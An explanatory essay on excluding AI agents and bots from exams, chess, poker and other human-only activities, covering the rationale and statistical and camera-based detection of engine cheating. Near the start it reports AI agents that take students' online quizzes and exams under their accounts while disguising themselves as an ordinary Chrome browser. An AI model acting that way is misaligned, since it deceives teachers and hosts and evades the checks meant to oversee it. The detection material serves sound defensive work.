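# Which human competitions and markets should exclude AI agents, and how exclusion is enforced

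## What excluding AI agents means and the reasons given for it

A student enrolled in an online course can give an AI program the password to the course website and tell it to take a quiz. The program logs in, reads the questions, clicks the answers and presses submit, and the teacher sees a finished quiz under the student's name. *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), a warning from the California Virtual Campus, describes programs that do this on Canvas, a common course website, while presenting themselves as an ordinary browser such as Chrome. A physics instructor reports in the slides *Agentic AI* that one such program used a dummy student account to take an exam in a third-semester modern physics course and aced it.

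Online quizzes, chess tournaments, poker tables, ticket sales, dating apps and elections are among the many activities that organisers intend for people, but software can now enter most of them. Some organisers forbid this, some allow it on conditions, and many wrote their rules before the question came up.

### The terms

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as clicking, bidding or sending messages, to pursue a goal someone gave it. A bot is any program that takes part automatically, with or without an AI model, such as a twenty-line script that keeps reloading a ticket page. The host is the body that runs the contest, market or procedure and sets its rules, such as a university, a chess site or an election office. A human-only rule reserves participation, or some step of it, for people.

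Most existing rules don't distinguish agents from older bots. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a mistake. Older bots mostly did things that no single user could do, such as copying a competitor's whole price list, and did them for the company that ran them. An agent can do the same, but its user can also limit it to things the user could do, and is entitled to do, in person.

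People also use AI for assistance, which means they take part themselves but get help from a machine while doing so. Norman (2025), in *perplexity comet and online quizzes*, describes opening a quiz in his own test course with Comet, a browser that has an AI assistant in a sidebar, and asking the assistant for the answers. If he had left Comet to take the quiz without him, that would have been delegation, where a machine takes part in a person's place, under that person's name or account. 404 Media's *What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework* quotes an October 2025 statement by the Modern Language Association that warns of delegation, with agents completing assignments "without any student involvement".

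How a host can enforce an exclusion rule depends on whether an agent runs the account or a person enters the AI's answers. A host may be able to detect an agent from how the account behaves. But a person who reads answers off a second screen and types them in behaves like any other person, so the only evidence is in the answers.

### Forms of rule

A full ban is the simplest rule. Pattison and colleagues point to clauses such as "no bots" and "no automated access" in the terms of service of large websites, including eBay and Amazon. Under entry by permission, the host admits only machines it has approved. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity are in court partly over whether the user's permission should be enough by itself. A duty to disclose lets the agent in if it declares itself, for instance with an agent signature, a cryptographic mark on a web request that shows which agent or operator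 sent it.

Other hosts let machines compete in a separate division, which is a contest or ranking of their own. Chess programs, for example, have long had their own championships. The last approach is admission under controls, which stock exchanges use. Machines take part alongside people, but the machines or the firms that run them must keep within limits.

Hosts can combine these and apply them to a single step. For example, an employer might accept an AI-drafted application but require applicants to attend the interview themselves.

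### Reasons for keeping machines out

Hosts and their defenders give five main reasons.

- The contest measures human ability. A chess tournament ranks its players, and any of them could beat all the rest by copying moves from a phone.
- The host is rationing a scarce good per person. If each fan may buy four concert tickets, a program with a thousand accounts can buy four thousand.
- Machines could manipulate or flood the others. One lobbyist could send a public consultation fifty thousand comments overnight.
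- The right to take part belongs to persons. A voter has a ballot because she is a citizen, and her software is not one.
- The other participants want to deal with a human being. Someone who has exchanged messages on a dating app for two weeks presumably hopes that the person in the photographs wrote them.

Rules against better methods can look arbitrary, but the philosopher Bernard Suits explained in *What Is a Game?* (1967) that they are not arbitrary in a game, because the restriction is part of what the players are trying to do. Someone who only wanted a golf ball in a hole would put it there by hand rather than hit it with a stick from several hundred yards away. Golfers want to get it there with a club, and they are as efficient as they can be with one. Suits therefore thought it was not quite right to say that playing a game means choosing inefficient means.

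*The Elements of Sport* (Suits, 1973) turned this into a definition with four elements. A game has a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as an opponent lying on the floor for a count of ten. It has permitted means of reaching that goal, and "constitutive" rules that forbid the most efficient means. Its players accept the rules only so that the activity can take place, which Suits called the lusory attitude, from the Latin *ludus* (game). In short, Suits wrote, playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

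On Suits's account, a cheat cannot win. In his example, shooting a boxer through the head will keep him down for the count of ten, but it does not win the match. Similarly, a chess player who copies a program's moves can reach checkmate without having won at chess, but can still get the prize money. Suits says that the poker cheat has swapped the aim of winning for the aim of gaining money, and someone who entered with that aim will have little interest in what winning means. Hosts that offer prizes therefore need enforcement as well as good definitions.

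The account is limited as a case for exclusion because it explains what a rule does once players accept it, but not which rules they should accept. Chess in which both sides may consult a program also has constitutive rules and is just a different game. Defending the human-only version requires a further reason, which Suits gives. He says people play to realise capacities that ordinary life gives them little or no occasion to use, and a player whose program does the thinking realises none of them.

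Exams are not games in his sense either, because most students want the degree and would gladly skip the obstacles. The rule against agents has a practical purpose: a result obtained with an agent is not evidence of what the student can do. The rule is therefore justified only as far as there is good reason to certify the unaided skill. For example, an examiner who no longer cares about testing long division can allow calculators without losing anything.

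Rationing and flooding seem to justify something less than a ban in many cases. To enforce a limit of four tickets per fan, the host has to count people, and as long as it can do that, it matters less whether they buy through agents. One proposal for counting them is a personhood credential, a digital token showing that its holder is a real and distinct person. Agent use still matters somewhat, because if the sale is first come, first served, buyers with fast agents will beat buyers without them. Pattison and colleagues also cite early evidence that in negotiations between agents, the less capable agent predictably loses.

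Flooding does harm through the sheer number of submissions. Pattison and colleagues recount that in March 2026 an AI agent called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles and writing new ones. Volunteer reviewers quickly spotted it, it identified itself as an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. One such agent is a nuisance, but a few hundred could use up all the volunteers' time. Smaller hosts have less reviewing time to spare. *Student Game Development Competition Shut Down Because Kids Kept Submitting AI Slop* (Parrish, 2026) reports on a contest that closed because of its entries. A cap on entries per person might deal with the volume, but it would not help a judge tell whether a student made the game.

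The claim that some rights belong to persons has a different source, the political theorist Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983). Walzer argued that different goods should be distributed according to different principles, and that every society has "blocked exchanges", things that money may not buy. *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), a reader's summary of the chapter on these exchanges, lists human beings, votes, officials' decisions, criminal justice and exemptions from jury duty among them. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which proposes markets in which AI agents trade with one another, cites Walzer when cautioning that some goods can be exchanged only within their own sphere.

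Walzer was writing about sale, but a voter who lets an agent choose the candidate has sold nothing. The argument therefore needs a further step, which Satz (2023) comes close to providing in *Democracy & “Noxious” Markets*. She argues that a market in votes would be wrong even if everyone were fully informed, nobody had more market power than anyone else and every trade left both parties better off. Such a market would still distort the norm of one person, one vote, and voters would be trading "an asset they do not fully own as individuals". If the vote is not entirely the voter's to sell, it is arguably not hers to give to a neighbour or a program either.

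This applies more clearly to deciding how to vote than to casting the ballot. Britain lets some voters appoint a proxy to cast their ballot, and few people think this corrupts the election, because the voter is supposed to have made the choice. The list of blocked exchanges also changes over time. Satz notes that military service was a core duty of citizenship for much of American history, but has been a voluntary job since the draft ended in 1973. Waldron (1995), in *Money and Complex Equality*, objects to Walzer's whole method of sorting goods by whether money may buy them, and argues that we should question what a good means to a society instead of taking it as given. That seems right for agents too, because people who defend a custom of doing something in person still have to explain what would go wrong without it.

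The wish to deal with a human being is the hardest of the five reasons to test, because the only harm may be discovering that the other party was an AI. Even Pattison and colleagues, who favour broad access for agents, accept that support groups and other forums for humans may exclude them. They want such exceptions to be rare and each one to be concretely justified.

### Reasons against

The main argument against exclusion is that people should be free to delegate. Pattison and colleagues hold that anyone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an authorised agent, which relies on that person's right and needs no new one of its own. They compare the agent to a browser and argue that a website should not make access depend on which browser a visitor prefers. One objection is that a host may stop customers from lending their accounts to other people, so it should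 be able to stop them from lending accounts to software. They reply that a friend who borrows an account gets something he would otherwise have had to pay for, while an agent gets nothing for itself and was never going to be a customer.

This argument is persuasive for shopping or paying bills. It is much less persuasive for exams and tournaments, where the host offers entrants only the chance to give their own performance. A student's right to sit an exam, for example, doesn't include a right to have an agent sit it for them.

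Disabled people have a stronger claim to use agents than people who want them for convenience. Pattison and colleagues briefly note that a general right to block user-authorised software is hard to reconcile with the legality of screen readers, the programs that read a page aloud to blind users. An agent could do more than a screen reader, for example by filling in a long form for someone who cannot use a mouse. This is assistance as long as the user chooses the answers, and becomes delegation when the agent chooses them. A host that looks for machine-like clicking cannot tell the two apart.

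Hosts' stated reasons may also differ from their real ones. A shop may say "security" when it wants to stop customers from comparing prices or steer them to its own agent. Pattison and colleagues would require any restriction to pass three tests: it must serve its stated aim, no milder measure could achieve that aim, and its harms must not outweigh its benefits. They think protecting a competitive position fails, and protecting advertising revenue probably does too, because the law lets people use ad blockers. Server costs are a legitimate reason. Platforms told them that an agent answering one query can produce twenty times the traffic of a human user. But most of the load from AI bots comes from programs collecting training data, which a host can block without blocking agents that act for users. By one estimate, these programs produced up to 32 times as much traffic as such agents in 2025.

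The last objection is that a human-only rule may punish only the honest. TomWikiAssist disclosed that it was an AI agent and lost its access, while an agent that passes itself off as Chrome keeps its access. *Six Words and a Login*, an AI-assisted post by a blogger writing as rawveg, relays New York Times reporting from August 2026 that educators had asked AI companies to make agents identify themselves on course websites and that the companies had declined. Perplexity cited students' privacy and security. Students who obey the rule then do the work themselves, compete with students who break it, and gain nothing from the rule unless the host can catch the rule-breakers.

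### The arithmetic of detection

Catching cheats means accusing some people who did nothing wrong. Suppose 1,000,000 people play on a site and the base rate of cheating, the share of players who break the rule, is 1%. A test that catches 80% of cheats and wrongly flags 0.5% of honest players would flag 8,000 cheats and 4,950 honest players.

The test flags 8,000 of the 10,000 cheats and misses 2,000. It also flags 0.5% of the 990,000 honest players, which is 4,950 people. These are the false positives, honest humans wrongly flagged as machines or cheats. Of the 12,950 players the site has now flagged, 38% are innocent.

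In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of cheats the test catches and *f* the share of honest players it flags, the innocent fraction of those flagged is *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *sb*]. The base rate matters enormously, and it is usually the number the host knows least about. With the same test and the same million players:

| Players who cheat | Cheats flagged | Innocents flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
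|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 800 | 4,995 | 86% |
| 1% | 8,000 | 4,950 | 38% |
| 10% | 80,000 | 4,500 | 5% |

A host can demand stronger evidence before it flags anyone. With one false positive per 100,000 honest players, the test flags about 10 innocent players instead of 4,950. A stricter test usually misses more cheats, though. If it caught only 40% of them, the site would flag 4,000 cheats and miss 6,000. Many hosts would accept that when the penalty is a public ban.

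A second test of the 12,950 flagged players would leave 6,400 cheats and about 25 innocent players flagged if it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's. In practice the mistakes are likely to be related, because whatever made an honest player look odd the first time will often do so again. Repeated testing can also flag more honest players. If a site applies a test with a 0.5% false-positive rate to every game and treats any single flag as proof, it will wrongly flag about 39% of honest players over a hundred games, if the errors are independent.

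The harm done by 4,950 false positives depends on what happens to the people flagged. They only take up the site's staff time if a flag just prompts someone to look at the games, but 4,950 people are punished unjustly if it leads straight to a ban or a failed course. AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) reports that American universities are turning away from AI detectors even as chatbots make large-scale cheating easier than ever.

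## Chess and the statistical detection of engine use

Chess organisers have faced this problem for about twenty years. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik, then the world champion, by four points to two, and programs have become much stronger since. Chess programs that find stronger moves than any human, known as engines, now run on ordinary phones, so the results of a tournament that allowed them would mostly depend on who had one.

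Cheating is easier to detect in chess than in an online quiz because every move is recorded and anyone can run an engine afterwards to see what it would have played. This check works the same whether a person copied the moves from a second screen or an AI agent ran the whole account, because the moves are the same.

### What the rules forbid

The world chess federation's *Fair Play Regulations* (FIDE, 2024) define cheating as the deliberate use of electronic devices or any other outside source of information or advice during a game. The definition also covers fixing results, playing under a false identity, and failed attempts to cheat. A player who merely brings a phone into the playing hall, or refuses a search, commits a lesser offence. This helps arbiters because finding a phone is much easier than showing how its owner used it.

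Chess.com, the largest chess site, requires members to play only their own moves. Its help page, *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*, bans engines, bots, browser extensions, tablebases (databases of solved endgames) and advice from friends or coaches. Members may not let anyone else use their account, and they may not cheat even if they suspect their opponent is cheating. Lichess, a free site run by a charity, also bans engine help, but it gives programs separate accounts labeled "BOT" so people can choose to play a machine.

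In correspondence chess, by contrast, the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets players use engines. It had little choice, because players have days for each move and play from home over many months. Nobody could monitor them for that long, and players who ignored a ban would have won the titles. Players now compete at directing engines and judging which suggestions to trust. The drawback is that most games at the top level end in draws.

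Chess.com has a similar format, Daily chess, in which members may consult opening books but not engines. The site published an anonymous confession by a master who had used an engine in this kind of format and argued that correspondence-style chess should always allow it, "as it does in official tournaments". Either rule works if both opponents follow it.

### Regan's method

FIDE currently approves one statistical method, that of Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo. *HOW TO CATCH A CHESS CHEATER*, a 2014 profile of him, reported roughly one cheating case a month worldwide, with about half involving teenagers. At the time, FIDE's rules had no guidance on punishing illegal computer help, and Regan monitored most major events himself.

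His method estimates how often an honest player with the suspect's rating would choose the engine's move, counts how often the suspect did, and calculates how unlikely the difference would be if the suspect had played honestly. A chess rating summarises a player's past results. A strong club player might be rated 2100, and the world's best about 2800.

The calculation starts with the positions the player faced. An engine scores the available moves in each one, and the model turns the scores into probabilities. Regan's slides *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* give the basic version as

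*p*ᵢ = *p*₁ · exp(−(δᵢ/*s*)ᶜ)

*p*₁ is the probability that the player chooses the engine's best move, *p*ᵢ is the probability of another move, and δᵢ is how much worse the engine rates that move. The probabilities add up to 1, which fixes *p*₁. The settings *s* and *c* describe the player's skill. Players with a low *s* notice small differences between moves, and players with a high *c* seldom make large mistakes.

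In an invented example, a position has three sensible moves. The second is a fifth of a pawn worse than the best, and the third is a whole pawn worse. A player with *s* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.5 would play the best move 78% of the time, the second 19% and the third 3%. A weaker player with *s* = 0.2 would play them 68%, 25% and 7% of the time.

Adding up the probabilities of the engine's first choice over all the positions gives the expected number of matches. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, write the comparison with the actual number as

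*z* = (Σ*m*ᵢ − Σ*r*ᵢ) / √(Σ*r*ᵢ(1 − *r*ᵢ))

where *r*ᵢ is the predicted chance of a match in position *i*, and *m*ᵢ is 1 if the player matched the engine there and 0 if not. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation in the total. The z-score is therefore the number of standard deviations by which the player beat expectations.

Regan (2025), in *Arbiters Corner April 2025*, tells tournament officials that a player rated near 2100 should match the engine Stockfish 16 on about 50 of every 100 moves. As a simplified example, suppose such a player makes 300 moves, and treat each as a coin toss. The expected number of matches is 150, and the standard deviation is √(300 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 8.7. If the player matched 186 times, the excess is 36 and *z* is about 4.2. Roughly 1.6 of every 100,000 honest performances would score that high by chance.

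The result depends heavily on the player's rating. Our player matched the engine on 62% of moves, and Regan expects 61% from someone rated 2800. The same 186 matches from a player with that rating, one of the world's best, would give a *z* of about 0.4, which is not suspicious. The method therefore detects play above a player's rating, so an honest teenager who has improved faster than her rating will look somewhat suspicious. Regan adjusts for this in at least some of his work by estimating how far young players' ratings fell behind during the pandemic.

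An honest player will also match the engine more often if an opponent's blunders leave them with many obvious moves. If our player's positions had been so easy that we should have expected 165 matches from an honest player, *z* would drop from 4.2 to about 2.4.

Regan uses two tests partly for this reason. The quick one, which he calls screening, compares players with broad averages for their rating and can cover a whole tournament within an hour of the games finishing. It puts everyone on a scale where 50 is normal and 5 points are one standard deviation. A score under 60 is ordinary. A score of 65 occurs naturally about 1 time in 750, so a very large event can be expected to produce one or two. In 2023, screening gave a 75, five standard deviations above normal, to a player rated in the 1400s who won only four points out of nine.

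The full test takes hours per game and evaluates the specific positions the player faced. Regan says it most often shows that the player had clearer choices than usual, and the score falls, often back into the normal range. He accepts only the full test as support for a verdict, and he has resisted making it available on demand at tournaments because he doesn't want officials to rush to judgment.

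### What score is enough

FIDE combines three of Regan's measures into one z-score. The measures are the share of moves that match the engine's first choice, the share that match any move the engine rates as equally good, and the average amount by which the player's moves fall short of the best. If the z-score is above a threshold, FIDE presumes that the player cheated, and the player has to rebut the presumption. The last column below applies each threshold to the simplified example of 300 moves.

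| Evidence | Threshold | Honest performances that reach it by chance | Matches needed, with 150 expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics alone, online | 4.25 | almost 1 in 100,000 | 187 |
| Statistics alone, in person | 5.00 | almost 1 in 3.5 million | 194 |
| Statistics in support of other evidence | 2.50 | about 1 in 160 | 172 |

Our player with 186 matches would fall one matching move short of triggering the online presumption. If an arbiter had found a phone on him, the same score would be far higher than FIDE requires.

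The threshold is higher in person because cheating is rarer there. Regan estimates that one player in 5,000 to 10,000 cheats in person, and up to one in 50 online. He also points out that FIDE's prize events produce nearly 100,000 individual performances a year. With a threshold of 4.25, about one honest player would cross it every year by luck. With a threshold of 5.00, this should happen about once in 35 years.

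FIDE says its online threshold of 4.25 gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 against fair play. This is near the top of the 99% to 99.9% confidence range that it thinks sports arbitrators require. FIDE seems to assume that most cheats play blatantly enough to reach the threshold. If only one in ten does, and 1% of players cheat, the odds are nearer 100 to 1. This is still strong evidence, but it is at the bottom of FIDE's range, and the accused then has to prove that they did not cheat.

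Reaching the 2.50 threshold is weak evidence of cheating by itself. In an open tournament with 320 honest players, two would reach it on average. FIDE therefore uses it only alongside other evidence, such as video or a device.

### How much the statistics miss

A z-score covers all of a player's analyzed moves, so occasional help is hard to detect when most of the play is honest. In the example above, luck alone routinely moves the total number of matches with the engine by eight or nine in either direction. An occasional hint adds very few matches to a grandmaster's total, and the grandmaster would have found some of those moves anyway. Yet one hint at the critical moment can decide a game between strong players, who may only need to know that a winning move exists.

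Turk and Polson tested their detector on simulated players whose degree of engine assistance they could set. It had essentially no chance of catching players who took help on a few moves per game, even over a long match, but it caught nearly all who relied on the engine for a large part of the game.

Turk and Polson also found that the z-score doesn't account for when a player's good moves came. Honest players tend to play worse as positions get harder, while someone who turns to an engine in difficulty plays better just after the position becomes hard, yet both can match the engine's moves the same number of times. Their test looks for this pattern. It updates its evidence after every game in a way that keeps an honest player's chance of ever being flagged below 1%, however many games it covers, which would solve the problem of repeated testing.

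The test flagged none of 400 honest simulated matches. However, Turk and Polson built the simulated cheats to show the very pattern the test is designed to detect, and real cheats may not show it. The test also did little better than chance on a single game when a player took slight help on every move. Ordinary totals easily detected that kind of help, so Turk and Polson recommend combining the two methods. They propose a study on real games as the next step, and they warn that the test's failure to flag a player does not show that the player is innocent.

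The best evidence on Regan's own method concerns false positives. His slides *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* describe millions of randomised trials on artificial "Frankenstein Players", which he used to check that honest scores follow the expected bell curve at every rating level. Because these trials simulate honest play, they cannot measure how many cheats the test misses. In another set of slides, *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, Regan answers "Yes" to whether his test is safe, but "Can improve?" to whether it is sensitive.

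### Chess.com's closures and appeals

Regan's full test would be too slow for Chess.com, which analyses about 20 million games a day. The site uses its own system, which combines more than 100 factors in a player's games and automatically closes accounts when the result is extremely improbable. About 85% of closures involve no human review. For titled players, such as grandmasters, a panel of analysts and experienced titled players reviews the games before an account is closed.

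Chess.com's bulletin *Fair Play Update* (2026) reports that the site closed 130,000 accounts in March 2026, about three a minute, including those of 18 titled players. When the monthly total was somewhat lower, TarjeiJS put closures at 0.3% of monthly active users in *100,000 Accounts Closed Per Month As Chess.com Eyes New Anti-Cheating Measures*. The figures include people who lost games on purpose to face weaker opponents, so not every closure was for engine use.

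Chess.com members help by reporting each other, though most reports don't lead to an account closure. *Speed Chess Championship Continues As 2026 Approaches*, a community update from the site, lists about a million reports in October 2025 against 105,000 closures. The site also refunded 36.9 million rating points that month, which repaired some of the damage to opponents' ratings.

Chess.com acknowledges that it closes some innocent players' accounts, but argues that a stricter standard of proof would let tens of thousands of cheats continue. It says it makes very few mistakes and cites its appeals as evidence. From January to March 2025, it closed about 314,000 accounts, reviewed 28,000 appeals and granted 0.2% of them, or roughly 56.

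The low success rate of appeals is weak evidence that the detection is accurate. Few appeals would succeed if nearly everyone was guilty, but also if the reviewers rarely changed their minds. The team that runs the detection also decides the appeals, and it keeps its methods secret so that cheaters can't learn from them, which means an innocent player has to answer evidence he can't see. More than nine in ten players whose accounts were closed never had an appeal reviewed, and some of them may have just opened another account or moved to another site.

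Chess.com says that the Harvard statistician Natesh Pillai confirmed in 2016 that its cheat-detection system worked as intended, and that the American federation, US Chess, endorsed it in 2020 after a review by the federation's own experts. Chess.com's account of the two reviews includes no error rates. The company has also shown the system to dozens of strong players under non-disclosure agreements. Several of them praise it warmly, but their praise is little evidence of how often the system is wrong.

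### The Titled Tuesday study

Titled Tuesday is Chess.com's regular online prize tournament for titled players, many of whom suspected that cheating was widespread in it. In *Estimating Cheating Rates in Titled Tuesday* (2024), the site's Fair Play Team tried to estimate the cheating rate from results alone, without looking at the moves.

The team trained a model to predict the chance of a win, draw or loss in each game from the two players' ratings and other facts about them. It then simulated every tournament thousands of times and found the range that contained about 95% of each player's simulated scores. Players whose real scores were above their range were counted as overperformers. Some honest players will overperform by luck, so the team used the simulations to calculate how many to expect and subtracted that number from the actual count to estimate how many players cheated.

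In one tournament in July 2023, for example, 8 of 438 players overperformed, compared with the model's prediction of 5. The surplus of 3 gives an estimated cheating rate of 0.68%. The estimate for a single event is very rough, because 17% of the simulations produced 8 or more overperformers by luck. Over more than three years of events, the estimate was above zero nearly two-thirds of the time and below 2% in 99% of cases.

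The team also compared overperformance with its own closures over one year:

| Group | Players | Share closed for cheating in the event | Approximate number closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overperformed at least once | 674 | 3.6% | 24 |
| Never overperformed | 3,666 | 0.7% | 26 |

Overperformers were about five times as likely as other players to lose their accounts. But a rule based only on overperformance would have missed 26 of the roughly 50 players whose accounts Chess.com eventually closed, and would have flagged 650 players whose accounts it never closed for cheating in the event. Surprising results therefore justify little more than examining a player's games.

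The same table casts doubt on the headline estimate. If half the players caught never overperformed, a method that counts overperformers may undercount cheats. The team recognized part of this problem and repeated the analysis on groups of 10 and 20 consecutive tournaments, where the effects of occasional cheating should add up. The estimates rose somewhat but mostly stayed below 2%. The model also relies partly on Chess.com ratings. Someone who has cheated for years already has a rating inflated by cheating, so their results will fit comfortably within the model's predictions.

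Regan's separate analysis, *Evidence against widespread cheating in Titled Tuesday competitions*, avoids this problem. He trained his formulas only on fast games played in person in 2019, and used FIDE's ratings for slow chess instead of the site's own. He made several adjustments, including one of 60 rating points for the faster time limit. He argues that widespread cheating could be hidden in the results only if errors in these adjustments cancelled it out almost exactly. Two methods with different weaknesses thus point to a low rate of cheating, though neither can rule out that some players take a hint now and then.

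### Proctor

Since September 2025, Chess.com has relied much more on watching players. Everyone who enters its prize events, including the world's best, must use Proctor, a program that runs the site in a locked-down browser. Staff can see the player through front and back cameras, listen to the room, watch the desktop and list every running application. They may also ask the player to show them the room. Exam boards use similar supervision.

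Before Proctor, staff relied on Zoom calls, to which they mainly summoned players who were doing unusually well. Korley (2025), in *Proctor Eliminates Most Cheating in Prize Events*, explains that a call could interrupt someone in the middle of the best tournament of his life, and that most players never faced the same conditions. Under Proctor, all players face the same conditions.

Korley, who works on Chess.com's fair play team, reports that account closures in prize events halved. After the Proctor software became compulsory, the team closed six accounts for offences it saw through the software, mostly people playing under someone else's name or taking advice from a person nearby. The team decided all six cases from video, without statistics. Between June and the time of writing, it found one case of engine use on Proctor, which dated from before the full rollout. *Fair Play Update* (2025),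 the November bulletin, adds that all but a couple of that month's 16 closures of titled players' accounts came from games outside prize events.

These are small numbers from the company that makes the software, and fewer closures could mean that cheats have become better at hiding. Korley also reports that suspicious performances by players who were off camera, which used to need long investigations, have nearly vanished. This is better evidence, because a cheat who had only hidden his phone better would still be playing too well. Proctor would be less effective against someone who took very occasional hints from a device the cameras missed.

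Proctor also has drawbacks. Players have complained about lag and trouble with VPNs, and they have to let a company film their homes. Players competing for prize money may accept this, but millions of casual players probably won't point two cameras at themselves for a five-minute game, so casual games still have to rely on statistical detection.

### Phones in toilets

In-person cases have also depended on physical evidence. At the Spanish Team Championship in 2024, officials became suspicious of the Ukrainian-born grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko because he kept going to the same toilet cubicle. ChessBase's *FIDE announces final decision on Shevchenko's case* (2025) reports that investigators linked him to mobile phones that were later found.

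In March 2025, FIDE's ethics commission banned Kirill Shevchenko for three years, with one year suspended. According to ChessBase's *Ethics Commission sanctions Kirill Shevchenko with a ban of three years* (2025), the commission found that he had hidden a phone but could not determine with certainty that he had used it to gain an advantage. After he appealed, FIDE announced that its appeal chamber had unanimously confirmed his guilt, kept the ban and revoked his grandmaster title.

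*FIDE Strips Shevchenko Of GM Title, Upholds 3-Year Ban In Cheating Case* lists Shevchenko as one of only four players to lose the grandmaster title. One of the others had rigged tournament results. The other two, Gaioz Nigalidze (2015) and Igors Rausis (2019), had cheated, and their cases, like Shevchenko's, involved a phone in a toilet. Statistics can still help at in-person events, because a high score can show arbiters whom to watch, but a search can expose a player who used an engine for one move, which no z-score will do.

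### Public accusations

The best-known dispute of recent years, which involved no phone, began in September 2022, when Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, lost to the 19-year-old American Hans Niemann at a tournament in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew the next day and later publicly accused Niemann of cheating. Niemann admitted to having cheated online when he was younger but denied cheating in person. Chess.com then released a 72-page report, described in the Los Angeles Times' *A top expert on chess cheating* (2022), which concluded that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, some for prize money.

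The organisers had asked Regan to examine Niemann's recent play. Time's *A Cheating Scandal Has Rocked the Chess World* reports that he found it within the normal range for Niemann's rating, and that he was dismayed when Carlsen made the accusation without apparent statistical evidence. Silver, writing for ChessBase, adds that Regan had analysed two years of Niemann's games, including online ones, and saw no reason to suspect him. This conflicts with Chess.com's allegations less than it seems to, because much of the online cheating that Chess.com alleged was older. Regan complained that Niemann's lawsuit against his accusers stretched Regan's statements too far. The parties settled in 2023, and FIDE later fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason but cleared him of making a reckless accusation.

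The dispute left Niemann with no way to clear himself. Regan said explicitly that a normal result did not exonerate Niemann, and he was right, because the statistics show little about occasional help. An accusation of cheating in one game is therefore nearly impossible to disprove. Chess.com had made matters worse by usually keeping its closures of titled players' accounts private, so other players had to rely on rumour about who had cheated before. TarjeiJS reports in *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday* that Chess.com changed this policy in 2024 and now publicly marks the accounts of titled players who cheat in prize events or reoffend on a second-chance account.

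A year after the Niemann affair, Kramnik suggested that the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura's score of 45.5 points from 46 online games was too good to be honest. Turk and Polson use the case to illustrate the common fallacy of assuming that if an event is improbable, innocence is too. Nakamura plays a huge number of online games, often against much weaker opponents, so anyone who searches them for his best streak will find a remarkable one. Chess.com had produced nearly 2,000 reports on his games and found no cheating. A later statistical analysis, which Polson co-wrote, put the probability that he was innocent at about 99.6%.

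Kramnik later accused others, including Daniel Naroditsky, an American grandmaster and popular teacher, who denied the accusation. Naroditsky died in October 2025, aged 29, from an abnormal heartbeat that a toxicology report attributed to an accidental overdose. In his last livestream, he said, "if I start doing well, people assume the worst of intentions" (Brown, 2026, *Chess federation suspends former world champion*). Kramnik called the death a tragedy and said there was no factual basis for linking him to it.

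FIDE's rules forbid public or private accusations without reasonable grounds, but a player may always report a suspicion privately to an arbiter. The rules also treat a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it rests only on someone playing better than his rating. In July 2026 FIDE announced that its ethics commission had banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, for offences that included bullying and unjustified public accusations. The commission did not rule on whether his statistical method worked, because he had never fully disclosed it. Kramnik appealed, and according to РИА Новости Спорт's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026), the Court of Arbitration for Sport set the hearing for 4 December 2026.

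## Online poker and the removal of bots

Online poker players win money from each other, so a site that closes a bot's account has to work out which players lost to the bot and whether any of their money is still in the account. A chess site that catches a cheat can compensate the victims by restoring their rating points.

Luck also makes skill hard to judge from results. Around 2013 a Russian professional who plays as "Feruell" lost about $20,000 to a rival in a few hundred hands and suspected the rival of using a bot, according to Bloomberg's podcast *The Geniuses Who Invented the World's Best Poker Bots* (2024). A few hundred hands are too few to tell. Poker players count their results in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand, and *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts a strong professional's winnings at about 5 big blinds per hundred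 hands. Suppose luck typically moves the result of a hundred hands by 90 big blinds in either direction (the standard deviation). After 10,000 hands the professional should be 500 big blinds ahead, but the typical swing from luck is 900. He would have to play about 585,000 hands before his expected winnings were 4.25 standard deviations above zero, the level at which the chess federation presumes cheating online. Even those winnings would show only that he plays well, not whether he uses a bot.

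One organisation can also run many bot accounts at once, known as a bot farm, and fill a hundred seats around the clock. Human professionals take beginners' money too, but they have to sleep and can only follow so many tables. This difference in scale is probably the best reason for a human-only rule in poker.

### How strong bots are and what they cost

Computers took longer to master poker than chess because poker players hide their cards and bluff. In 2008 a program called Polaris beat professionals at limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet. But in no-limit hold'em, where players may bet everything they have, professionals still beat the best program in 2015. Two years later Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, won $1,766,250 in chips from four professionals in one-on-one play. Brown later said in an interview, quoted in *AI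 Finds A Way* (2026), that the margin "really shocked the poker community". In 2019 Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, beat professionals at tables of six, a common format online.

These programs approximate a Nash equilibrium, which in a one-on-one game is a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, even one who knows the strategy. A program that plays it doesn't need to read its opponents, because it bluffs just often enough that they gain nothing by always calling or always folding.

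The amount of computing needed for strong poker programs fell quickly. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that Libratus used more than 15 million core-hours, where a core-hour is one processor core running for an hour. Pluribus computed its basic strategy in about 12,400 core-hours, which would have cost around $150 on rented servers. The poker training company GTO Wizard now has a program that beat Slumbot, the winner of the last annual computer poker championship, by 19.4 big blinds per hundred hands over 150,000 hands.

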